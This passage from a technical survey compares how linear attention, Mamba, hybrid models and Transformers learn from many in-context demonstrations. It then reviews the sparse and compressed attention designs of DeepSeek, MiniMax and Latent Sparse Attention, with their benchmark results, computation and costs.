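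Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used multi-query associative recall to measure how many pairs a layer can retrieve. The prompt lists key-value pairs of random tokens, then repeats some of the keys, and the model has to supply their values. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a layer whose state held S numbers retrieved about S/32 pairs, or about 32 pairs for a state of 1,024 numbers. Varying the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million at a fixed state size made much less difference.

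With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, four times as large, the number of pairs fell to about S/36. Their language models used a 32,000-token vocabulary and a state of about 130,000 numbers per layer, for which that ratio gives roughly 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on prompts with 4,096 pairs. Plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, and DeltaNet, which erases what the memory returns for a key before writing the new value, retrieved 3,442. A layer that stored every token of every 30-token demonstration as a separate association would be full after about 120 demonstrations. A language model has many layers and does not need every word, so its limit is probably higher, but it still has one, whereas a KV cache can keep storing demonstrations until memory runs out.

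The effect of state size is more consistent across papers than the ranking of designs. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), accuracy also rises with state size, but plain linear attention fails with as few as 16 pairs at every size tried, and a gated version does better. Lindqvist and Orvieto found instead that plain linear attention was among the best designs and that gated versions learned more slowly. Training details probably explain the difference.

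### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether models learn to copy in practice. They trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights on random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the Mamba models. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 letters had to copy strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately past 50 letters, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A Transformer with a position encoding designed for the task stayed nearly perfect.

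The Transformers seemed to copy by searching the original string for the last few letters they had written and taking the letter that came next. When Jelassi and colleagues put repeated runs of five or more letters in a string, accuracy dropped, because the lookup then had two possible matches.

In a lookup task, Mamba's performance on long strings depended on the position of the question. In one version, the model read a string of letters and then a short sequence from it, and had to give the letters that followed that sequence in the string. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the 30 letters it was trained on. When the short sequence came first, Mamba generalised perfectly to longer strings, since it could hold the sequence in its state and ignore everything that did not match.

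Few-shot prompts normally put the test item after the demonstrations, which is the harder order for a recurrent model. Putting the test item first would reduce how much the model has to remember, but the processed demonstrations could no longer be cached and reused across test items.

Pretrained Mamba models showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared them with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Each prompt contained a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models generally predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. On SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs of text, the two families did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba fell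 behind as the paragraphs got longer.

### Regression, parity and retrieval

A phone book is an extreme case because no entry helps predict another. Most tasks taught through examples have a rule, and a rule may fit in a small memory. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) built a suite that covers both kinds of task. For each task, they trained Transformers and Mamba models from scratch on prompts made of input-output pairs. Each prompt used a new randomly drawn function, which the model had to work out from the examples. They compared models with roughly the same number of weights and the same amount of training computation.

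| Task | What the model has to work out from the prompt | Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 weights | 41 | Good | Good |
| Sparse linear regression | 20 weights, of which 17 are zero | 101 | Good | Good |
| Small neural network | The output of a random two-layer network | 101 | Good | Good |
| Worked steps | A small network, with its intermediate values shown | 101 | Good | Good |
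| Decision tree | A tree of yes-or-no splits, four levels deep | 101 | Good | Behind |
| Regression with varied outliers | A linear rule, with half the examples misleading | 101 | Good | Behind |
| Regression with identical outliers | A linear rule, with 90% of the examples useless | 512 | Behind | Good |
| Sparse parity | Which two of ten ±1 inputs, multiplied, give the answer | 140 | Fails | Good |
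| Vector retrieval | Which vector goes with a given key | 32 pairs | Good | Fails |

Linear regression requires little memory. With 20 inputs, the best-fitting weights depend on the examples only through 230 sums of products, 210 between pairs of inputs (including each input with itself) and 20 between an input and the output. A model that keeps these running totals can discard the examples and still compute the same weights, whether there are 40 examples or 40,000. Sparse parity on two of ten inputs also requires little memory, because there are only 45 possible pairs. A model can keep a list of the pairs and remove those that an example contradicts.

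The Transformer did no better than chance on sparse parity, even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba solved it. A version of Mamba with S4's fixed parameters did equally well, so selection was not the reason. Park and colleagues suspect that Mamba succeeded because of its gating or the short convolution at the start of each block, which mixes neighbouring tokens.

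In a retrieval task, the pairs cannot be compressed into a shorter summary. In Park and colleagues' test, Mamba's mean squared error stayed above 0.1 in every setting with 32 pairs, while the Transformer retrieved the vectors easily. Lindqvist and Orvieto's test used thousands of pairs, but two differences may explain the apparent conflict. Park and colleagues drew new random vectors for each batch, so the model could not learn a fixed set of tokens, and their models were much smaller.

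Decision trees fall in between. A four-level tree has only 15 splits and 16 leaf values, so its description is short, but a model can't find them by keeping a simple running total and may need to go back to earlier examples while it works out the splits.

The hybrid model, MambaFormer, replaces a Transformer's feed-forward networks with Mamba blocks and its position encoding with another Mamba block. It matched the better of the pure Transformer and pure Mamba models on all nine tasks, including parity and retrieval. A single attention layer in the middle of a four-layer Mamba model significantly improved retrieval. That agrees with the benchmark results for Jamba, another hybrid.

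Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, ran a similar comparison but also tested prompts with more examples than the models had trained on. For linear regression, the models trained on 40 examples per prompt. Beyond 40, Mamba got substantially worse in all three training runs, while two of the three Transformer runs hardly changed. With 160 examples, Mamba's middle layers reached a good answer, but its later layers made it worse. On decision trees and small neural networks, where the models trained on 100 examples per prompt, both architectures kept improving beyond 100.

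These results suggest that a fixed-size memory does the most harm on tasks the model solves by finding a close match, which Zou and colleagues found gain the most from added demonstrations. The parallel is imperfect, because a classifier can also work from a summary, such as an average for each of the 77 labels, which takes up much less room than thousands of bank messages.

### Proofs about learning from examples without full attention

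Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, explain much of this pattern theoretically. They study a form of linear regression in which an output may depend on an earlier input instead of the current one. A model predicts each output in turn, and they add up how much its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

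When the model only has to combine evidence about the rule, a one-layer state space model with fixed parameters does as well as any method that weighs evidence only by its age. One-layer linear attention does slightly worse because it weighs everything in its window equally. When the model has to pick out an earlier input by its content, a state space model with Mamba-style gates needs exponentially more width than softmax attention for the same growth in error. Experiments with Llama-style Transformers and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, were consistent with these results.

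Oh and colleagues proved that Mamba can learn a nonlinear function from examples in its prompt. Each output is y = g(β · x) plus noise, where g is a fixed polynomial and the direction β changes from prompt to prompt. The input x has d coordinates, but β is nonzero only within a set of r coordinates that is the same for every prompt. The model has to learn those r coordinates in training and find β from the prompt.

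Plain linear attention has trouble with some curves because it sums the products of inputs and outputs. For a curve such as z³ − 3z, these products average to zero, so β cannot be recovered from their sum. Mamba's gate depends on the output, which in effect replaces y with a curved function of y, so the products no longer average to zero. Oh and colleagues show that about r³ examples are enough at test time, or r⁶ if g is symmetric around zero. Earlier work had shown that a softmax Transformer achieves a comparable rate by other means. The published bound for linear Transformers has an exponent that grows with the degree of g, so it is much worse for high-degree curves.

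The proof covers a single simplified Mamba layer, with parts of the gate fixed by hand so that the model forgets almost nothing. It also assumes training prompts with more than d¹⁶ examples. The experiments used d = 32, for which d¹⁶ exceeds 10²⁴, but their training prompts had only 64 examples. A 12-layer Mamba matched a 6-layer Transformer of similar size on test prompts with up to 40 examples. When the models were trained on only 16 examples per prompt, the Transformer got much worse but Mamba did not.

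Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, analyse linear Transformers more broadly. They treat a prompt as a random sample from some unknown distribution of tokens, and the model's task as learning how the right answer to a query depends on that distribution. Training uses N such prompts, each with N³ tokens. Their bound on the squared error shrinks as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

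```
error ≤ constant × N^(−ξ / (2ξ + γ/(γ−1)))
```

The number γ, which is above 1, describes how far the prompts' distributions may differ from a normal distribution. The number ξ is larger when only a few directions in the token vectors affect the similarity between tokens. Liu and Zhou assume that the importance of successive directions decays as a power law, and they report a fast decay of this kind in the attention weights of real language models. They also assume that the tokens are not too spread out (a bounded fourth moment) and that a wide neural network could represent the true answer.

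The exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is the result's main appeal. At best, it approaches −1/2. At that rate, halving the error bound takes four times as many training prompts, each 64 times as long.

This rate is for training. It gives little information about the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt, because the prompts contain no labelled examples. The model's width also grows with N, so the theorem doesn't show how a linear Transformer with a fixed memory performs as the prompt gets longer.

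### Full attention also falls behind

Unlike the comparisons so far, which use the Transformer as the standard, Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, compared it with the best possible predictor. They trained GPT-2-style Transformers on prompts of 50 examples and tested them on up to 100. The hidden function was a random mixture of sine and cosine waves with up to ten frequencies, and each example gave one noisy point on the curve. The model had to infer both the number of frequencies and their weights.

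The best possible method for this problem is Bayesian model averaging. It fits the curve once for each possible number of frequencies and averages the fits according to how probable the examples make each one. Joo and Klabjan then measured efficiency in examples:

```
performance ratio = examples the Transformer needs to reach a given error
                    / examples the best method needs to reach it
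```

A ratio of 1.5 means the Transformer needs 50% more examples. The ratio is an average over nine combinations of noise and signal strength, and the calculation was repeated for easier and harder targets.

For easy targets, which took the Transformer an average of 19 examples or fewer, the ratio was at most about 1.1. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and about 1.45 for the hardest. Joo and Klabjan also found that the Transformer did better than standard statistical methods that pick a single number of frequencies when there were few examples, but worse when there were many. For the hardest targets, the Transformer failed to reach the required error in about a fifth of the cases, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

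The Transformer's error kept falling with more examples, though each extra example reduced it less than it could have. This differs from the collapse that Zou and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 at 128,000 tokens.

Joo and Klabjan explain this by splitting the error into two parts. The Bayes risk is the uncertainty that remains even for the best method, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. The excess risk is the gap between the Transformer and the best method, and in their experiments it stopped shrinking after a few examples.

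Suppose the best method's error after t examples is 1/√t and the Transformer's is always 0.05 higher. To reach an error of 0.5, the best method needs 4 examples and the Transformer needs 5. To reach 0.2 they need 25 and 45, and to reach 0.1 they need 100 and 400. The Transformer's error never falls to 0.05. With few examples, the gap between the methods is small compared with the error they share.

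Joo and Klabjan's theorem generalizes this argument, but it assumes without proving that the gap never closes. They base the assumption on their plots. Larger models and longer training prompts narrowed the gap without changing its shape. The inefficiency also appeared within the 50 examples used in training, so unfamiliar prompt lengths can't be the whole cause.

The theorem does not depend on the model's design, so it would also apply to Mamba or linear attention. So if the accuracy of one of these models stops improving after a few hundred examples, its memory may be full, or it may have reached the kind of floor that Joo and Klabjan found in full attention.

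### How far the results carry over to language

In synthetic tests, models train on the task they are tested on, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons on real language with larger models might give different results.

Their own results on artificial languages give reason for caution. On GINC, a set of sequences from a random text generator, an LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s, scored highest at 96.4%, against 87.1% for Mamba and 84.2% for the Transformer. This reverses the usual ranking on real language, where LSTMs typically do worse than Transformers. The ranking was more typical on RegBench, where the model has to continue strings that follow a randomly generated grammar. After the longer of two training runs, the Transformer scored 98.9%, Mamba 87.8% and MambaFormer 99.8%. But in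 the RegBench tests in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), recurrent models and Transformers perform about equally well once they are large enough.

Other researchers are more optimistic about what synthetic tasks can predict. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses a test suite of small synthetic tasks, including associative recall. The suite's designers found that results on these tasks predict how model designs rank in large-scale language modelling. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) accepts the correlation but argues that good recall in language depends both on memory capacity and on the model adjusting how much of its memory it uses as the text goes on.

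Grazzi and colleagues tested pretrained models on 27 short language tasks, such as translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals. With five examples per prompt, Mamba with 2.8 billion weights did about as well as GPT-J, a Transformer with 6 billion, and came close to LLaMA with 7 billion. It also beat RWKV models of similar size. Five short examples fit easily in Mamba's state, so this result is consistent with its failures on long phone books and gives little indication of how well it would do with 500 examples.

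Lindqvist and Orvieto provide the best-matched evidence on language. They trained five language models of about 340 million weights on the same 15 billion tokens of web text, one with softmax attention and four with versions of linear attention. The five models predicted most tokens almost equally well. The linear models were worse at predicting the second half of a rare word pair that had already occurred in the text, where a model can benefit from looking back. Such tokens made up only 1.7% of the text, so the difference hardly affected overall prediction quality.

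The gap between the softmax and linear models also depended on how the prompt asked for the information. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in documents for TriviaQA questions and checked whether the models gave the altered answer. With the ordinary question, the softmax model did so 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer in the document, the rates were 73.8% and 60.3%. Demonstrations in a fixed template also repeat their wording, but the same words come before every label, so the model has to match the content of the example.

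Ordinary training did not reliably teach a linear model to copy from its context, though the softmax model learned to do it. After further training on copying, the linear model could reproduce long passages, so it already had the capacity to do so. Lindqvist and Orvieto then changed only the last 20% of ordinary training. They repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. With these changes, the linear model matched a softmax model with standard training on long-distance recall, but became slightly worse at general prediction. A pretrained linear model's poor score with many demonstrations may therefore be due as much to its training as to the size of its memory.

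## Sparse attention in models now in use

Most large open models kept full attention long after Reformer and Longformer had introduced designs that needed less computation. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists full attention for Llama 3, Qwen2, GLM-4 and Mixtral in 2024, and for Qwen3 in 2025. Google's Gemma 2 was an early exception, alternating local and global attention layers from August 2024. By late 2026, several developers' models used a small extra network, called an indexer, to choose which earlier tokens each token may attend to. The indexer selects tokens by content, as Reformer's hashing did, but it learns how to select them during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the attention design of their leading models, so these details come from open models, most of them Chinese.

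### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the first widely used design of this type in September 2025 and described it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each token t, a layer does the following:

1. The indexer computes a score for every earlier token s. It derives several short queries q and weights w from token t, and one short key k from token s:

```
index score(t, s) = sum over heads j of w_(t,j) × max(0, q_(t,j) · k_s)
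```

2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. It runs ordinary softmax attention over those 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest. All attention heads share the same selection.

The indexer scores every earlier token, as full attention does, but uses much less computation per token because it has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers. *IndexCache* (2026) estimates that it needs about a tenth of the computing resources of the main attention for the same number of operations.

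Ordinary training cannot teach the indexer what to select, because a small change in a token's score usually doesn't change whether it is in the top 2,048. DeepSeek therefore trained the indexer to predict how much combined weight the attention heads gave each token. It started from a trained model with full attention and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps. Then it turned on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens, so that the rest of the network could adapt.

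The new model and the one it started from, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, had the same later training, so they are more closely matched than most designs that are compared, although the sparse model was also trained on an extra 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek found that the two performed similarly on standard benchmarks, and users of a public comparison site rated them about equally. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside evaluator's set of questions about long documents.

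In a prompt of 30-token demonstrations, the 2,048 tokens that each token selects amount to about 68 demonstrations. Every token makes its own selection in every layer, so a 30-token test item could draw on up to 61,440 different tokens in one layer, or about 2,000 demonstrations. A task that depends on a few close matches should therefore lose little accuracy, provided that the indexer finds them.

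The computation in the attention step now grows in proportion to the prompt's length L, but the indexer still makes about L²/2 comparisons in every layer. Each comparison takes little computation, so together they are a small part of the total at 100,000 tokens, but they become the largest part at several million.

### Compression in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the number of items to score. Its two models, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion, both alternate between two types of layer.

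Compressed Sparse Attention merges each group of four tokens into one entry by taking a weighted average with learned weights. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its group, so neighbouring entries overlap. The indexer scores these entries instead of single tokens, and attention then runs on the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in Pro or 512 in Flash.

Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. It has no indexer, so each token attends to all the entries. In both types of layer, a token also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, much like Longformer's window.

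A demonstration of 30 tokens takes up seven or eight entries in a compressed sparse layer, enough to keep its input and label separate. In a heavily compressed layer, about four demonstrations share one entry. Such a layer can pass on general information about a group of examples, as EvaLM's chunk summaries did, but it probably cannot pick out the label of a single example, so the other layers would have to do that.

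DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 would need. For Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. Compression divides the attention work in prefill by a constant, but in both designs that work still grows with the square of the prompt length L, since for each token the indexer scores L/4 entries and the heavily compressed layers read L/128.

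The company reduced computation further in September 2026 with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, which nearly halves the computation in prefill. Many layers reuse the cache and the selections of an earlier layer. In the upper half of the network, one indexer scans the whole prompt and marks about 16,000 promising positions, and later indexers search only among those. Indexers in the lower half still scan the whole prompt.

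The smaller cache is the change that matters most for prompts with many demonstrations. DeepSeek reports that the part of the cache that grows with the prompt takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 bytes in Llama-3.1-8B. A cached set of 4,000 demonstrations, or 120,000 tokens, would take about 107 MB instead of 15.7 GB. Storing a separate prompt for each of a hundred tasks, which was impractical in the tests of Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, would take about 11 GB.

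Other groups are working on the indexer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so it lets each layer attend to an earlier indexer's selection while its own indexer is still running. *AttentionIndex* (2026) replaces the full scan with an inverted-file index, a structure from search engines, and measures how many of the true top entries the faster search recovers.

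### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its MiniMax-01 model, from January of that year, had seven layers of linear attention for every layer of softmax attention. The linear layers used Lightning Attention, which *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes as a running table that fades at a fixed rate:

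```
S_t = γ × S_(t−1) + value_t × key_t
```

The rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and differs between heads. With γ = 0.999, a demonstration 3,000 tokens back has about 5% of its original weight. The softmax layers can still look up any demonstration exactly, but they still make n² comparisons, so the hybrid reduces the quadratic work to an eighth.

MiniMax kept this design for its M1 model in June 2025 but dropped it for M2 in October, which has full attention in all 62 layers. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, MiniMax's head of pretraining, attributed the decision mainly to the difficulty of testing. On the benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU (exam questions) and LongBench (long documents), the hybrid looked as good as full attention, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team developed new measurements of this weakness and improved the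 hybrid until it seemed to catch up. However, Sun did not know whether those measurements would still predict real performance at the next scale, or what other weaknesses they missed.

The other reason was the software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers and worked poorly with prefix caching, which reuses stored work when two prompts begin with the same text. A KV cache can be cut at any token, but a linear layer's state covers everything up to the point where it was saved, so the software has to save a copy wherever later prompts might diverge. This is a serious drawback for conversations but a small one for a fixed set of demonstrations, where one saved state after the last example is enough.

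MiniMax also tried replacing some of M2's full attention with sliding windows, training existing models for hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results, measured before instruction tuning. In-context learning here is HELMET's many-shot category, which uses numbered labels. Common words is a RULER task in which a model must find the most frequent words in a long list. In MTOB, a model must translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and other reference material in the prompt.

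| Test | Full attention | Partly sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| HELMET in-context learning | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The windows did not lower scores on MMLU or at 32,000 tokens, but they lowered scores by three points on labelled demonstrations and by 15 to 18 points on learning a language from a book. The difference fits the distinction between similar-sample and all-sample tasks. A few remaining full-attention layers may be enough to find a matching example, while translation requires combining grammar rules, vocabulary and sample sentences from across the prompt.

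Sun thought that the model had formed its retrieval patterns early in training and that later training could hardly change them. One could keep full attention in the heads responsible for these patterns, but the team could not reliably identify all of those heads.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) describes the design that replaced full attention in MiniMax's next model, M3. It divides the prompt into blocks of 128 tokens. An indexer scores every earlier token, gives each block its highest token score, and keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. Attention then covers at most 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2. Each of the model's four groups of attention heads selects its own blocks. Whole blocks are easier for a GPU to read than scattered tokens, but selecting one relevant demonstration also brings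 in about three neighbouring demonstrations, which may be irrelevant and take up part of the 2,048 tokens.

Three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model were trained on 3 trillion tokens each. One had full attention, one had sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. Their scores on most benchmarks were close. At 128,000 tokens, the version that switched scored 72.8 on HELMET's in-context learning tasks, compared with 70.4 for full attention. On ranking and retrieving passages, it scored 32.5, compared with 34.6 for full attention. So a model trained with full attention could switch to sparse attention and keep its ability to use demonstrations, which the sliding-window versions of M2 had failed to do. This is probably because an indexer can still select tokens from a demonstration 100,000 tokens back, which a sliding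 window would exclude.

These tests have the weakness Sun described. Most are standard benchmarks, on which the hybrid of early 2025 also looked equal to full attention. MiniMax was satisfied enough to release M3, but outsiders cannot tell from the release how the model compares with a full-attention version at full size.

The paper's formulas also show how much of the work is still quadratic. For a prompt of N tokens, 64 query heads of width 128 and 4 groups:

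```
full attention:   2 × 64 × 128 × N²   = 16,384 N²
indexer:          4 × 128 × N²        = 512 N²
sparse attention: 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048 × N = 67 million × N
```

The calculation uses an index width of 128, the value that reproduces the paper's own total. At a million tokens, the sparse layer does 28.4 times less arithmetic than full attention, and the indexer accounts for 89% of what remains. The reduction cannot exceed 32 times at any prompt length, because the indexer alone does 1/32 as much arithmetic as full attention. At 30,000 tokens, or 1,000 short demonstrations, the reduction is only about six times. Measured prefill at a million tokens was 14.2 times faster, because the formulas leave out the time spent selecting blocks and moving data.

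### Latent Sparse Attention

Kubicek and colleagues, at the London company Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, timed indexing in one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model already scores tokens in groups of four, but at ten million tokens the indexer still took 98% of the layer's prefill time. The layer would have been 58 times faster if indexing took no time.

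Their method, Latent Sparse Attention, published in October 2026, sorts the keys into clusters of similar content so that a query can score one centre per cluster. In the version for existing models, two small trained matrices per layer first project each key and query down to 64 numbers. The layer then prepares the prompt:

1. It adds together the projected keys of every four neighbouring tokens.
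2. Whenever 512 tokens have arrived, it clusters them. Each group of four starts as its own cluster, and the software repeatedly merges the clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance of the keys from their centre. It stops at 64 clusters, which average eight tokens and hold at most 16.
3. It stores the centre of each cluster and a list of the tokens in it. The clusters never change after that.

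To process a new token, the layer scores the cluster centres and unpacks the highest-scoring clusters until it has 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. It then attends to those tokens, the first four tokens of the prompt and the latest 512. Clusters of similar tokens have an advantage over blocks of neighbouring tokens, because a block's summary can hide one relevant token among many irrelevant ones.

This flat search is still quadratic because it has about one centre for every eight tokens. The hierarchical version groups every four clusters into a larger one and repeats this to build higher levels. The search for each query starts at the top, keeps the best 2,048 clusters at each level and continues only inside those. The number of centres scored per query grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length L, so the computation for prefill grows as L log L.

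The table compares these designs for a token at the end of 4,000 demonstrations of 30 tokens each. It leaves out the few recent tokens that most designs always include.

| Design | Items scored to make the selection | What attention then reads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 120,000 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compressed sparse layer | 30,000 groups of 4 | 512 groups |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, heavily compressed layer | None | All 938 groups of 128 |
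| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 120,000 tokens | 16 blocks of 128 |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat | About 15,000 clusters | 2,048 tokens |

At ten million tokens, one attention layer processed prompts 22.7 times faster with the method than with GLM-5.3-Flash's original sparse attention, and 72.4 times faster than with full attention in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The speedup over GLM's original attention was 3.5 times at one million tokens and 2.1 times at 512,000. It is smaller for the whole model, because the other layers take as long as before. With eight GPUs sharing the prompt, GLM-5.3-Flash's wait for the first token fell from 451.5 seconds to about 200 at ten million tokens, but hardly changed at 512,000 and one million. Nearly all the many-shot prompts in the benchmarks discussed earlier are shorter than that, so the method would speed them up little.

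Accuracy held up better in the flat version than in the hierarchical one. The main test was RULER, which has 13 tasks, most of them about finding planted facts in long text. On Qwen, the flat version stayed within five points of full attention up to a million tokens and scored 63.9 at ten million, against 59.9 for full attention. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it trailed the original by up to eight points between two and five million tokens and was within four points at ten million. The tests at these lengths used 20 prompts per task, 260 in all, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. The hierarchical version scored close to the flat one on Qwen, but on GLM-5.3-Flash it scored 55.8 at ten million tokens, against 66.8 for the flat version. The hierarchical version is the only one whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the context length, but according to the paper, it should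 overtake the flat version in prefill speed only beyond ten million tokens.

In a smaller but fairer comparison, the same team trained five models of about 500 million weights on the same data, with attention in every fourth layer and linear attention in the others. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 34.7 on RULER, the new method 32.2, two other sparse designs 19.2 and 14.6, and a sliding window 3.0. All the sparse versions attended to about 2,560 tokens, so the differences among them come from which tokens they selected.

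According to 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the paper's appendix also reports a test of ideal selection, which measures how few tokens a model needs apart from the problem of finding them. When each query in Qwen3.8-27B attended only to its 512 most relevant keys at 128,000 tokens, the model kept 98% of its full-attention accuracy on RULER.

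### Windows and prices at the end of 2026

DeepSeek made a million-token window the default for all its official services in April 2026, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which mixes sparse with linear attention, followed in August. Two smaller companies offer longer windows. The table gives the scores each developer reported.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Developer's scores on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | MRCR 83.5 and CorpusQA 62.0, both at 1 million (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
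| SubQ Savant | 4 million | RULER 92.6 at 4 million, AA-LCR 84.5, LongBench v2 68 (Subquadratic) |
| Fern 0.1 | Up to 10 million | RULER at 10 million: 100% on single needles, 45% on multi-hop questions (Mirendil) |

Subquadratic introduced Savant on 2 December 2026. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) states that the computation for both selection and attention grows in proportion to prompt length. The published waiting times fit this claim. The first token takes 10.28 seconds at one million tokens and 45 seconds at four million, which is about 4.4 times as long. Purely quadratic growth would make it 16 times as long. If the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, no selection this fast can match full attention on every possible prompt, so Savant's accuracy has to be judged from its test scores.

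A user's cost depends heavily on caching. When DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in September 2025, it cut its price for new input from $0.56 to $0.28 per million tokens and charged $0.028 for input already in its cache. At those rates, 4,000 demonstrations of 30 tokens cost 3.4 cents the first time and, once cached, a third of a cent with each later question. Subquadratic says Savant costs less than Anthropic's small Haiku models on long prompts.

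Very long prompts cost far more to process. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour in its own cost estimates. At that rent, the eight GPUs that served GLM-5.3-Flash in Kubicek and colleagues' test would cost about 8 cents for a prompt of one million tokens and about $2 for one of ten million. Latent Sparse Attention would lower the ten-million-token cost to about 90 cents. The real rent for those GPUs is probably higher, but providers also save by serving many users at once.

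### What the developers test

Most of the published tests require a model to find something. In MRCR, from OpenAI, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must give the answer to a particular one. In RULER, the model must retrieve planted sentences, called needles. CorpusQA, AA-LCR and LongBench v2 use questions about real documents, and DeepSWE tests changes to software.

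Scores on these tests depend on more than the attention mechanism. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44.7 on MRCR at a million tokens when it answered immediately and 83.3 when it reasoned first, with the same weights and attention. Written reasoning probably lets the model search the prompt several times, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean it can find the answer in one pass through its layers.

Fern is better at finding facts than at combining them. It finds every single needle in ten million tokens but answers only 45% of multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place. It is unclear how many of its failures were caused by length, since these questions are hard in short prompts too. At 128,000 tokens, Lai and colleagues' full-attention model averaged only 47.8 on RULER's question-answering tasks, which include multi-hop questions.

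*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble when a task needs several lookups in a row. It studies blocks that combine recurrent layers with attention to a few selected entries. The memory such a block needs grows polynomially with the input if the task requires more consecutive lookups than the block can make, but only logarithmically if the block can make enough. Deployed models stack dozens of layers and can write out intermediate results, so the theorem does not predict their scores, but it explains why a selection that works perfectly for retrieving one item can fail when a task requires a chain of lookups.

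### Tests with many demonstrations

Among these developers' papers, only MiniMax's report separate scores for tasks with many demonstrations. On the HELMET benchmark, selecting blocks raised the score by 2.4 points and sliding windows lowered it by 3.1. Both results compare versions of one model family, but differences of two or three points are small for this benchmark, and all of HELMET's many-demonstration tasks are classification.

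LongBench v2 also has 21 many-shot learning questions out of 503, about 4%, but the developers publish only the total score. Kubicek and colleagues used a 60-question sample, which would contain two or three many-shot questions.

DeepSeek's other tests use few examples. The largest number in its V4 paper is 25, for two sets of short factual questions, though the model's window can hold about 33,000 examples of 30 tokens each.
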